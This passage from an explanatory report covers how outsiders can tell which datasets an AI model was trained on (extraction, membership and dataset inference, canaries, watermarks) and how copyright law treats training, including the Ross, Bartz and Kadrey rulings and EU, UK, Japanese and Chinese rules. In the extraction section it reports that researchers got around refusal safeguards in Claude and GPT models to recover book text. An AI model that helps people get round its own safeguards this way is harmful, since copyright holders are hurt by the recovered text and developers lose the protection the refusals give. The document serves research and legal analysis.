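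A better reading of the law would not reveal false labels. LicenseRec would accept the MIT label on the pirated books in Books3 as readily as a genuine one. AutoCompliance has a better chance of detecting the problem because it looks for sources, but it depends on somebody having described them accurately online. The uploader and the author may be the only people who know whether the author gave permission.

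The tools are least useful when a developer doesn't disclose the training data. LicenseRec and MG Analyzer need someone to list the datasets, and AutoCompliance needs a page to start from. In their 2025 study, Jewitt's team could trace proprietary models forward to the applications that used them, but usually not back to their training data. A licence check on such a model may produce no warnings only because it had no datasets to check.

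## Can anyone tell which datasets an undisclosed model was trained on?

Even if a developer does not list its datasets, an outsider can sometimes identify part of the training data from what the developer has said or from how the model behaves. Much depends on the outsider's access to the model. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) defines black-box access as the ability only to send prompts and read the answers. With grey-box access, the tester also sees the probability that the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word). All closed chatbots allow black-box access, but their developers often hide the probabilities.

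| Evidence | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| The developer's own statements | Published documents |
| Verbatim output | Black-box access and the original text |
| Membership inference on one record | Usually grey-box access |
| A test over a whole dataset | Usually grey-box access, plus comparable records that were never public |
| Marks planted before publication | Black-box or grey-box access, depending on the mark, plus the secret key |

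### What the developer has said

A few developers publish their training data along with their models. The Allen Institute did so for OLMo 2, so anyone can search the data for a particular dataset or passage. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developers of Llama and Qwen release the weights but not the training data. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers have become more secretive partly because of copyright lawsuits.

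A developer's admission that it used a dataset is strong evidence, because the developer has little reason to lie about it. A list of training data that omits a dataset is much weaker evidence that the developer didn't use it, since the list may be incomplete. Stated cutoff dates can also mislead. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, note that OpenAI acknowledges using some data from after its models' official cutoff dates.

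### Text that the model reproduces

If a model outputs a long, distinctive passage from a dataset word for word, it is unlikely to be a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues quantify this with the false-positive rate, which is how often a test would wrongly indicate that a developer used the data. If a tester tries P prompts, and U continuations are plausible and about equally likely, the false-positive rate is at most about P/U. With 1,000 prompts and a billion plausible continuations, that limit is one in a million. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" doesn't show that a model was trained on the data, because U is tiny. Nobody can count U exactly for real prose, so researchers use rules of thumb, such as requiring a short prompt and an output of at least 50 tokens.

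In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. In single runs on the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% of the text nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards in the Claude and GPT models but not in the other two.

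Harry Potter is not typical. The team mainly chose books that another model was known to have memorised heavily, yet most of their experiments on eleven in-copyright books yielded 10% or less. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books*, which measured verbatim extraction from 14 models with downloadable weights, also stresses that models do not memorise all their training data. Failing to extract a book is therefore weak evidence that the developer left it out of the training data.

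A model's ability to summarise a book is much weaker evidence that it was trained on the book than its ability to reproduce the text. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but Zhang and colleagues reply that a model could learn to do this from the books' Wikipedia pages. Courts have noticed this difference. According to Ahmed and colleagues, judges in two American cases on AI training remarked that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models reproduced their works, while a German court, in a case against OpenAI, treated both memorised text and outputs as possible infringing copies.

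*On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's answers closely resembled existing copyleft code in at most 3.35% of cases. Giving ChatGPT more context made close matches more likely. By the P/U argument, those matches are weaker evidence that the model was trained on the code, because a detailed prompt leaves fewer plausible ways to continue. Matches on routine functions are also weak evidence, since there are few plausible ways to write them. Without the original licence notice, a user cannot tell from the code alone which terms apply.

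### Testing a single record

Membership inference looks for subtler traces than whole passages. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced it for models that sort records into categories, and tested it on models trained with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. For language models, the usual starting point is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of L tokens to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_L,

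loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L.

The loss is about 0.69 if every token has a probability of 1/2, and about 2.3 if every token has a probability of 1/10. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so the simplest test flags any text whose loss is below some threshold as likely training data.

Predictable text has a low loss whether or not a developer trained on it, so a low loss alone does not show that the text was in the training data. Later tests are meant to correct for this. Min-K% considers only the tokens with the lowest probabilities. Another test compares the loss with how much zlib, a compression program, can shrink the text.

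Researchers usually score these tests by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In 2023, Min-K% seemed to do well on the WikiMIA benchmark, which compared old Wikipedia articles with articles written after the models' training data was collected. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) measured an AUC of about 0.7 for Min-K% on WikiMIA, but only about 0.5 when the training and non-training Wikipedia articles came from the same period.

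They then replaced the old articles in WikiMIA with others of similar age that the developers had held back from training. None of the articles in the comparison were now training data, but the AUC was still 0.7, so the test had detected the age of the articles. Wang and colleagues report that Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed this even more clearly with a classifier that only counted words and never used the language model. It correctly identified 94.7% of the supposed training articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, far better than the best membership test on that benchmark.

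Two benchmarks from 2026 removed most of this problem, and the tests did much worse on them. *CheckMIABench*, by Wang and colleagues, uses Pythia, a family of open models trained on The Pile. Pythia's developers shuffled the data before training and saved copies of the models during it. The researchers could therefore take a copy saved late in the first pass through the data and compare records from before that point with records from after it. They tried six published tests on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, and none had an AUC significantly above 0.5.

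*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights. It matched training and non-training texts by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best of 18 tests for telling them apart had an average AUC of 0.68. The zlib test averaged 0.59 on data from the first, general stage of training and 0.78 on the smaller, selected datasets used in the middle stage. Curated mathematics, including GSM8K, was the easiest to detect. Deliberately mismatching the two samples changed AUCs by as much as 0.42.

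An AUC of 0.68 is useful to a researcher but a poor basis for accusing a firm over one document. Hayes and colleagues have made stronger tests work on data from the first stage of training, but Wang and colleagues note that these tests require training many comparison models, which is extremely expensive. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often wrongly flag records that closely resemble training records. A positive result may therefore show that a developer used something similar to the flagged record, but not which item it was.

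### Combining many records

A signal that is too weak for one record can be convincing over a thousand. Dataset inference applies this idea by comparing the average score of the suspect records with that of a comparison sample. When each suspect record has its own matching comparison text, a standard statistic for the difference is

t = (average difference) × √n / (standard deviation of the differences),

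where n is the number of pairs. Suppose training shifts the scores by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 100 pairs, t is 1, and chance alone would produce a value at least that high about one time in six. With 1,000 pairs, t is about 3.2, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tests. These probabilities are called p-values.

Maini and colleagues developed a test for language models that does not need matched pairs. An author supplies passages they suspect a developer used and comparable passages that were never public. The method uses half of each sample to weight 52 membership scores, which estimate whether a passage was in the training data, and the other half for the final test. The researchers tried it on Pythia models and all 20 parts of The Pile. With 1,000 passages from each sample, the p-value was below 0.1 for every part. When they compared two sets of unused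 passages, they found no false positives at that threshold.

A threshold of 0.1 is lenient, because it allows a one-in-ten chance of a false accusation, though many of the p-values were far lower. The comparison sample is a more serious concern. Wang and colleagues point out that Pythia's developers removed duplicates from the training data for some of the models but not from the held-back data, so the two could differ for reasons unrelated to training. The false-positive check could not reveal this, because it compared held-back passages only with each other. But Maini and colleagues got stronger results for the models whose training data still contained duplicates, so this difference probably doesn't fully explain the results.

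The method also needs grey-box access. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes a method that needs only a model's outputs, but it does not work if the developer trained on fewer than half of the records. A company that wants to buy a model without inheriting a legal dispute may want evidence that the developer did not use a dataset. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) proposes a way to look for it. If two capable models were not trained on a set of documents, they should rank them in roughly the same order by how hard they are to predict, so the method checks how closely the two rankings agree.

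### The case for a secret random draw

Zhang and colleagues argue that membership tests cannot prove that a model was trained on ordinary data, however good the tests become. To measure the false-positive rate directly, somebody would have to retrain the model many times without the disputed data. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model, because they have neither the rest of the training data nor the money. They have to use a comparison sample instead, and if it differs from the suspect data in any way that affects the loss, the false-positive rate is unknown.

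Researchers can reduce differences in style by comparing articles from just before and just after a model's cutoff date. Zhang and colleagues object that the stated date may be wrong and that the developer may have collected the site's articles much earlier. The test could then miss real use of older articles. Benchmarks such as *OLMo-Detect* avoid this problem by using models whose training data is public, but error rates measured on them may not apply to a commercial model.

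Maini and colleagues suggest using unpublished drafts for comparison. But a final draft is usually more polished than earlier ones, which could lower a model's loss on it even if the model never trained on it. A better solution is to create the comparison sample before publication and choose at random what to publish.

Suppose a creator prepares N + 1 versions of a record, publishes one at random and keeps the other N secret. Later, they measure a model's loss on every version. If the developer did not train on the published version, and the choice of version did not affect the training data in any other way, the losses have nothing to do with the draw. Only one version can have the lowest loss of all, so the chance that it is the published one is at most

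1 / (N + 1).

More generally, the chance that the published version is among the k lowest is at most k/(N + 1). The formula holds for any model and any training method because it relies only on the randomness of the creator's draw.

With 19 secret versions, one record gives a false-positive rate of 5%. This is too high for a serious accusation, since a creator who tested 20 models that weren't trained on the dataset would expect one false positive. Several records, each with its own draw, give much stronger evidence.

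| Records tested, each with 19 secret versions | Published version has the lowest loss | Probability without training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In that record | 1 in 20 |
| 3 | In all three | 1 in 8,000 |
| 10 | In four or more | About 1 in 1,000 |

The last row shows that the creator does not need a perfect score. By chance, the published version would come first for an average of only 0.5 out of ten records. But the creator has to choose the records and the pass mark before looking at the results. A court would probably also want proof that the draw was random and that the secret versions existed before publication.

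It is easy to overlook the condition that the random choice must not affect the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random and could just as well have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites, but not on the books, would still have a lower loss on the version with "Harry Potter" in it, because those sources repeat the name. The random part should therefore be something that nobody would repeat, such as a meaningless string hidden in a web page's code. In their example, a news site adds a random nine-digit number to each article. If the true number had the lowest loss of all possible numbers, the chance of a false positive would be one in a billion.

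### Marks planted before publication

The simplest mark is a unique string, often called a canary. The bias test *AgentFairBench* (2026) contains a 28-character canary and reports that the probability of it appearing at a given position in random text is about 2 in 10³⁴. If a model outputs the string, text from the benchmark must have been in its training data or its prompt. Failure to output it proves little, because the developer may have trained the model on paraphrased questions without the string.

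Meeus and colleagues tested longer marks, which they call copyright traps, by inserting made-up passages into 7,500 public-domain books. A partner team trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens, including these books. Existing tests could barely detect which unmarked books were in the training data. A 100-token passage was detectable when it appeared 1,000 times in a book (AUC 0.748), but passages repeated 100 times were not.

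Repeating a 100-token trap a thousand times adds 100,000 tokens, about the length of the average book in the experiment. An author could hardly print that much extra text, but a website can hide it from readers and still expose it to a crawler. Developers also routinely remove duplicate text, which could delete the traps by accident. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests making each copy slightly different, but says a determined developer may still be able to remove them.

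STAMP instead spreads the mark through the whole text. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) had a language model rewrite each record several times, with a different secret key nudging it towards certain words each time. They published one version, kept the rest private and compared the losses on the published and private versions with a paired test like the one for dataset inference. They tested the method by continuing to train a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion tokens, including marked copies of four benchmarks. Each benchmark appeared once and made up less than 0.001% of the data.

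STAMP detected all four datasets, with p-values from 0.0007 down to 0.0000066. Ordinary membership tests did no better than guessing, and Maini's dataset inference detected at most two. STAMP also detected abstracts of research papers (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹²) and 44 posts from the newsletter AI Snake Oil (p = 0.0024). Rastogi and colleagues had added these texts to the training data, so the result doesn't show whether any company used them.

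STAMP's false-positive rate is less certain. Rastogi and colleagues found no false positives on models that had not been trained on the marked texts. Huang and colleagues, who developed a rival method, repeated this check with 1,000 random sets of keys. On one benchmark, the test gave false positives 15.8% of the time, when the expected rate was 5%. They attribute this to the small number of keys, since a model may happen to give a lower loss to text written with a particular key.

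If a single random draw chooses the key that marks every published record, a thousand records still provide only one draw. With eight secret keys, the paired test then cannot guarantee a false-positive rate below 1 in 9, whatever p-value it gives. STAMP allows a different key for each record, and a creator who drew each key separately should largely avoid this problem.

Huang's own method works with black-box access. It marks a dataset through small edits that make the words in 250 secret, randomly chosen pairs of common words appear together more often. The tester then has the suspect model write thousands of exam-style questions and checks whether the secret pairs appear together more often than other pairs. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 2 to 9 billion weights on marked benchmarks. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, they detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs, compared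 with 36 for the best earlier black-box method. On models not trained on marked data, false alarms generally stayed below the set rate.

These are good results for fine-tuning, in which each model went through the marked data three times. Nobody has yet shown that the method works when the dataset is a tiny part of a large model's initial training. Even in fine-tuning, the test becomes less sensitive as other data is added. It detected the marked text in all four models when that text made up 3.3% of the tokens, but only in the two largest at 0.7%. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026) similarly finds that watermark tests can match loss-based ones if the developer used enough of the marked data.

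The random draw would work for images too. A photographer could make several versions of an image with tiny differences in the pixels, publish one at random, and later compare an image model's loss on all of them. Rastogi and colleagues leave images to future work, so their error rates for text don't show how well the method would work for images.

The biggest practical limitation of marking is that creators have to plant marks before publication, so nobody can mark the copies of ImageNet or CIFAR-10 that developers downloaded years ago. The makers of an existing dataset could still use dataset inference if they have kept a random part of it unpublished.

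### What can hide or confuse the evidence

Many of the tests do not work through commercial interfaces. STAMP and most membership tests need token probabilities, which Huang and colleagues say are not available for closed models such as Claude. Developers also train models to refuse to recite copyrighted text and may filter the outputs, so a refusal is weak evidence about what the training data contained.

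A popular text may be on hundreds of sites, so a model may reproduce it even if the developer excluded the owner's site. A test can still be right that the model was trained on the text, but the other copies weaken any claim about where the developer got it. Developers can also rewrite data before training. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026) shows that this weakens detection and offers a way to recover some of the signal.

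If a start-up fine-tunes another firm's model, traces of the original training data may survive in the product. A test on the product would therefore not show which firm had used the dataset. Testing the original model as well could help, if it is still available.

### What a positive test proves

A positive result from a sound test proves that somebody trained the model on the data or on material derived from it, but not which copy they used or which licence came with it. Suppose a university publishes a dataset under CC BY-NC and someone else re-uploads it with an MIT tag. A firm whose model tests positive may have downloaded either copy, or it may have bought a commercial licence from the university. The test result would be the same in each case, but a firm with a commercial licence would not be in breach.

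The source of the copy matters even more for datasets with contract terms, such as ImageNet, because the terms may not bind a firm that found the pictures on another site. Dataset makers could help trace a copy's source by putting a different mark in each copy they hand out. The mark would identify the original recipient but not necessarily the firm that trained the model, because the recipient may have passed the data on.

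Court-ordered disclosure can answer these questions more directly. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) mentions a US district court ruling that allowed data owners to inspect developers' training data for unauthorised use. Someone with access to the files can search them for a passage without relying on statistical tests. They could also use download logs, web addresses and saved licence files to find out where the firm got its copy, when, and on what terms.

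Even the final training files may not show which datasets a model was trained on. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* describes membership in training data as "an inherently fuzzy concept" and argues that disclosure should also cover where the data came from and how the developer processed it. If a firm merged several copies of a dataset or rewrote the text, the final files might not show the original source or licence, and only earlier records could identify them.

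A court could also give an expert access to a closed model's token probabilities, which would make grey-box tests possible. Maini and colleagues propose a trusted third party for this role. But a dataset's maker normally has to bring a case before getting such access, and at that stage may have only the model's public outputs as evidence.

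## Does copyright law require a licence for training at all?

A firm that trained a model on a dataset did not necessarily need a licence. If a copyright exception covers the training, a non-commercial term in the licence doesn't prevent it, because the term only limits a permission the firm doesn't need. However, the exception may not release the firm from a contract or cover its later uses of the data and the model. Copyright law also varies by country, so the same training run can be lawful in one country and infringing in another.

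### Fair use and the Ross case

American judges decide fair use by weighing four factors. The first is the purpose of the copying, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose or adds new meaning. The second is the nature of the copied work, since factual works get less protection than creative ones. The third is how much the defendant copied, and the fourth is how the copying affects the market for the work. No formula combines the factors, so a firm cannot be certain of the result before it trains a model.

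On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first American appeals court to apply these factors to AI training. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from court opinions. The search engine did not generate text.

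The court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how ROSS got its training data. ROSS already had about ten million court opinions, which nobody owns, but it needed examples of questions with good and bad answers. It hired a company called LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

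The trial judge found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 headnotes had been copied. ROSS had advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched.

ROSS argued that the headnotes were too close to the court opinions to deserve copyright. The Third Circuit disagreed, because the editors chose which point to cover and which facts to include. In a passage quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), Montgomery-Reeves found that these choices showed the "minimal 'creative spark'" that copyright requires. By the same reasoning, manually written labels or captions in a dataset can have their own copyright even if the material they describe is in the public domain.

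The appeals court agreed with the trial judge's result but not with all the reasoning. The table draws on accounts by the law firms Jenner & Block and Frankfurt Kurnit for the 2025 decision, and on the commentary *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) for the appeal.

| Factor | Trial court, 2025 | Third Circuit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Against ROSS | Against ROSS: both services help researchers find relevant law |
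| Nature of the work | For ROSS | Slightly for ROSS: headnotes are published and largely factual |
| Amount copied | For ROSS: its users never saw the headnotes | Against ROSS: it took more than it needed |
| Market effect | Against ROSS: harm to Westlaw and to a market for training data | Against ROSS: it was building a substitute for Westlaw |

ROSS's main argument about the purpose of its use was that Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, whereas ROSS used them only to train a program. The court accepted that this was "arguably" a slight difference, but it looked at what the program was for and called the use "minimally transformative, at best". A firm therefore can't rely only on its customers never seeing the training data.

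ROSS also compared itself to Google Books, which scanned whole libraries to build a search tool, and to software firms that copied code to make their programs work with other programs. According to Brinsa, the court replied that Google's tool had a different purpose from the books and could lead people to buy them. The software firms had needed to copy, while ROSS could have written its questions from the free opinions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. Many firms choose a public dataset to avoid collecting their own data, which would be a weak excuse under this reasoning.

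ROSS pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. (The 2,243 in the ruling are about 0.008%, so ROSS was presumably counting all the headnotes in dispute.) The court considered each headnote a complete work and saw no need for ROSS to copy any of them. A court may reject the same argument from a firm that uses a small part of a large dataset if each record is a work in its own right.

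Brinsa describes a footnote about ROSS employees who tried to get into Westlaw with other people's credentials or under false pretences. The court said that this also counted against ROSS, to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use. A company could face a similar problem if its employees use a university account to download a research-only dataset for it.

### Does a market for training licences defeat fair use?

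Some accounts describe the Ross ruling as much broader than it is. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that training is not fair use whenever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. If that were the rule, firms would need a licence for most professional text and images, because publishers and picture agencies already sell training licences.

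In summarising its holding, the court said the use was unfair because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. It did not mention a licensing market. Brinsa also explains the fourth factor in terms of the threat to Westlaw's existing market. Even if the judges gave some weight to lost licence fees, this would be one consideration within one factor, not a rule that a licensing market always defeats fair use.

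The broader reading probably comes partly from the 2025 trial ruling. Sag's (2025) *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* explains that the ruling did count harm to a market for legal AI training data. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* reports that Thomson Reuters repeated the argument on appeal. Thomson Reuters had refused to give ROSS a licence, so it was not claiming to have lost an actual sale to ROSS.

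Critics consider it circular to count lost licence fees as harm. Any copying without payment deprives the owner of a possible fee, but the owner is entitled to the fee only if the copying is unfair, which is what the court has to decide. American courts have partly avoided the problem by counting only licensing markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. The US Copyright Office took this approach to AI in 2025 and concluded that an available licensing market should weigh against fair use. Two federal judges in California rejected the lost-fee argument that same year, in Bartz and Kadrey.

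Only months earlier, in April 2026, the Third Circuit had upheld a ruling that it was probably fair use for UpCodes, a for-profit company, to publish building standards that governments have written into law. Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries* reports that the trial judge considered the evidence of market harm "at best equivocal". ROSS relied on the case at its hearing, but the law firm Sterne Kessler noted that UpCodes had a distinct purpose, telling people what the law is, while ROSS conceded that its product and Westlaw's were "at some level" the same to a user.

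Interest groups disagree about the merits and reach of the Ross decision. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls it a disservice to fair use and argues that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. Under this doctrine, copyright does not protect wording if there are only a few ways to express the idea. The objection is reasonable for a one-sentence statement of a legal rule, because an editor has few ways to word it accurately. It also matters for datasets, because there may be even fewer ways to word a short factual label such as "a dog on a beach".

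The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, takes the opposite view and expects the court's reasoning to matter for chatbots and image generators (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). The court's approach to purpose gives this view some support, because it does not depend on whether the model generates text. For any model, a judge could ask whether the finished product serves the same purpose as the works used to train it.

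The facts are easier to distinguish. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out that the case against ROSS involved a non-generative system, fairly uncreative summaries and more direct competition than the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Novels have stronger protection than headnotes, which helps rightsholders, but a chatbot is a less obvious substitute for a novel than ROSS was for Westlaw, which helps the AI companies. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court took care to say that this was not a generative AI case, but that lawyers still expect parties to test its reasoning in the pending suits.

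### Books3 and the California rulings

The dataset Books3 circulated under an MIT licence label, as Jewitt and colleagues recount, although the books' copyright owners had not given anyone permission to license them. The programmer Shawn Presser released it in 2020 as a free alternative to the private book collections of large AI companies. It contained the text of 196,640 books from Bibliotik, a pirate library, and became part of The Pile. Developers used Books3 to train models including Meta's LLaMA and the financial model BloombergGPT. The Danish Rights Alliance, which acts for publishers and other rightholders, forced its withdrawal in 2023.

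A firm that trained on Books3 could not rely on the MIT label, so its defence would depend on fair use. Two federal judges in San Francisco considered this defence in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books for its Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded Books3 in 2021 and then millions more pirated books from two other collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. It later bought printed books and scanned them. Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use because the models learned from them to produce something different. He ruled that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but he did not extend this to the pirated copies, which Anthropic had kept as a permanent library whether or not it trained on them.

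Anthropic then agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, which the court approved in July 2026. This came to roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works, before lawyers' fees. Anthropic paid to end claims about how it had acquired and kept the books. Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use, although Mills calls the sum a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. The settlement did not give Anthropic a licence for future training, and it is not a precedent for other courts.

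Books3 also mattered less to the settlement than its notoriety suggests. Alsup let the authors bring a class action over the books from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, but refused to certify a class for Books3 because the books and their owners were too hard to identify from its records. The settlement follows the same division, so an author whose book was only in Books3 would not have received a share, even though Anthropic had downloaded the book from a pirated collection.

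Judge Vince Chhabria decided Kadrey v. Meta two days after Alsup's ruling. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated books, including Books3. Chhabria also found fair use, but stressed that he was ruling on the evidence these authors had presented. He thought training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because a model can produce so many competing books that people buy fewer of the originals. The authors had barely developed this argument, which lawyers call market dilution, and had offered no real evidence for it.

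Alsup had dismissed a similar argument by comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would lead to more competing books. The judges also treated piracy differently. Chhabria assessed Meta's downloads as part of its training, while Alsup considered Anthropic's library a separate use. Alsup also doubted that a firm could justify taking a book from a pirate site when it could have bought a copy. Trial rulings do not bind other courts, so another court could follow either judge.

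A firm that downloads a public dataset from its maker's page is usually in a better position than Anthropic was with the pirated libraries, because the maker invited people to download it. But that invitation covers only rights the maker holds. If the dataset contains pirated works, Alsup's reasoning might make the firm liable for keeping them, whatever licence the dataset carries.

### Datasets made for training

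Fair use is probably harder to argue for a dataset's annotations than for the books or photographs in it. Alsup and Chhabria considered training transformative partly because people write books to be read, not to be used as examples for a computer. But if someone writes 50,000 questions and answers to teach language models, a firm that trains a chatbot on them is using the work for its original purpose, much as ROSS did, according to the Third Circuit.

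The circularity complaint is also weaker if the dataset's maker already sells training licences. If a company offers its dataset free under CC BY-NC and charges businesses for a commercial licence, a firm that trains a product on the free version avoids paying an existing price for that use. No court in the Bartz, Kadrey or Ross cases had to rule on this situation, but the loss would be much easier to prove than a novelist's loss of a hypothetical fee.

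A university that gives its dataset away and has never sold a licence would have less evidence of market harm. Its non-commercial term might show that it objects to commercial use, but fair use does not depend on the owner's consent. The firm could also argue that the annotations are too short or mechanical for copyright, or that it used them only for the facts they contain. Fair use for public datasets is therefore likely to depend a good deal on whether their makers earn money from them, which a licence label does not show.

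### Europe's mining exceptions

The EU has no general fair use doctrine, but its 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. The directive defines this as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Both exceptions cover copying from protected works and from databases protected by the European database right.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
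|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any, including commercial |
| Lawful access to the works | Required | Required |
| Can a rightholder opt out? | No | Yes |
| Can a contract override it? | No | The directive does not prevent this |

A firm building a product normally has to rely on Article 4, so it needs to know whether a rightholder has opted out. A rightholder opts out by reserving the right to mine a work, and must do so "expressly" and "in an appropriate manner". For works on the open web, the reservation has to be in a form that machines can read, such as metadata or a site's instructions to crawlers. The directive's preamble also mentions website terms as a possible place for it. For works that are not freely available online, the preamble allows other means, including a contract.

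The LAION case tested how clear an opt-out on a website has to be. When LAION downloaded the photographer's image in 2021, the picture agency's terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated programs. In December 2025, the Hamburg appeal court held the opt-out invalid. According to DLA Piper's *Can AI training result in copyright infringement?* (2026), the opt-out had to be machine-readable, and the photographer could not prove that it was at the time of the download.

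The emphasis on the date may help rightholders in newer cases. Current language models can read a site's terms, so a photographer could argue that the same sentence is machine-readable today. A firm could answer that ordinary crawlers still don't read prose, and that a reservation has to work for the software people use to collect data.

LAION won under both exceptions. The court accepted that LAION had acted for scientific research, and that checking an image against its caption also fell under Article 4. DLA Piper points out that the judges expressly limited their Article 4 finding to preparing the dataset, so a company training a commercial model cannot assume the ruling covers that training. The Federal Court of Justice could still decide the photographer's appeal differently.

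Whether a dataset licence counts as an opt-out depends on its wording and on how people get the data. CC BY-NC 4.0 is a poor candidate. It does not mention text and data mining, and it leaves copyright exceptions unaffected, so a court would have to find an express reservation in a document that seems to disclaim one. A restriction to "non-commercial research" behind a registration page, like ImageNet's, is a better candidate because the user has agreed to it, although it does not mention mining either. The clearest opt-out would be a sentence reserving all rights under Article 4, with a machine-readable version beside it.

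A dataset's maker can opt out only for rights it holds, so the photographers and writers whose work is in the dataset have to opt out themselves. If a photographer opts out on their own website and someone copies the picture into a dataset without including the opt-out, a firm that checks only the dataset's page will not find it. Courts have not settled whether the opt-out still binds that firm.

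Legislators seem to have assumed that Article 4 can cover AI training. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting Article 4 opt-outs. That requirement would make little sense if training always needed a licence. DLA Piper notes that the duty to have a copyright policy applies wherever the provider trains the model. But the AI Act does not specify that every kind of training qualifies as text and data mining.

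The EU's Court of Justice could clarify this in Like Company v. Google. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued Google over chatbot answers that drew on its articles. In April 2025, a Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether training the model behind such a chatbot involves reproduction and whether Article 4 covers it. The case was still pending when DLA Piper reviewed the law in April 2026. In March 2026, the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for new legislation on copyright and AI, but such a resolution doesn't change the law.

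### The United Kingdom, Japan and China

British law allows text and data mining without a licence only for non-commercial research. A university could use this exception for its own research, but a company that copies a protected dataset in Britain to train a product needs permission. The government consulted on an EU-style exception that would let rights holders opt out. DLA Piper wrote that, as of March 2026, it was unclear whether the law would move in that direction soon.

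Developers can easily avoid the British rule by training elsewhere. In Getty Images v. Stability AI, Getty claimed that Stability had copied its photographs in Britain to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability's witnesses said that all the work took place on foreign servers, and Getty dropped this part of its claim during the trial because it could not prove otherwise. The court therefore did not decide whether training in Britain would have infringed Getty's copyright.

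Japan is much more permissive. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act allows people to use a work for data analysis, including commercially, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings the work expresses. Copyright holders cannot opt out. A developer who trains a general model on photographs of streets would normally qualify, but one who trains a model to reproduce a particular artist's pictures might not, since people would enjoy the artist's expression in the results.

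The Japanese exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. The government's standard example is a firm that copies, without paying, a database sold for data analysis. A dataset offered free for research and for a fee to businesses is a similar case. So even in Japan, one of the most permissive countries for AI developers, a firm could need a licence for a dataset sold for training, although it could train freely on most of the works inside it.

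China's copyright law has no express exception for data mining. In a December 2024 case about images of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, a Hangzhou court suggested that training might be acceptable if it did not aim to use a work's original expression and did not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. DLA Piper cautions that Chinese courts do not have to follow this comment. Artists have sued the social media platform Xiaohongshu over its training data, and the streaming service iQIYI has sued the AI company MiniMax. Both cases were pending in April 2026.

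### Are the weights a copy or an adaptation?

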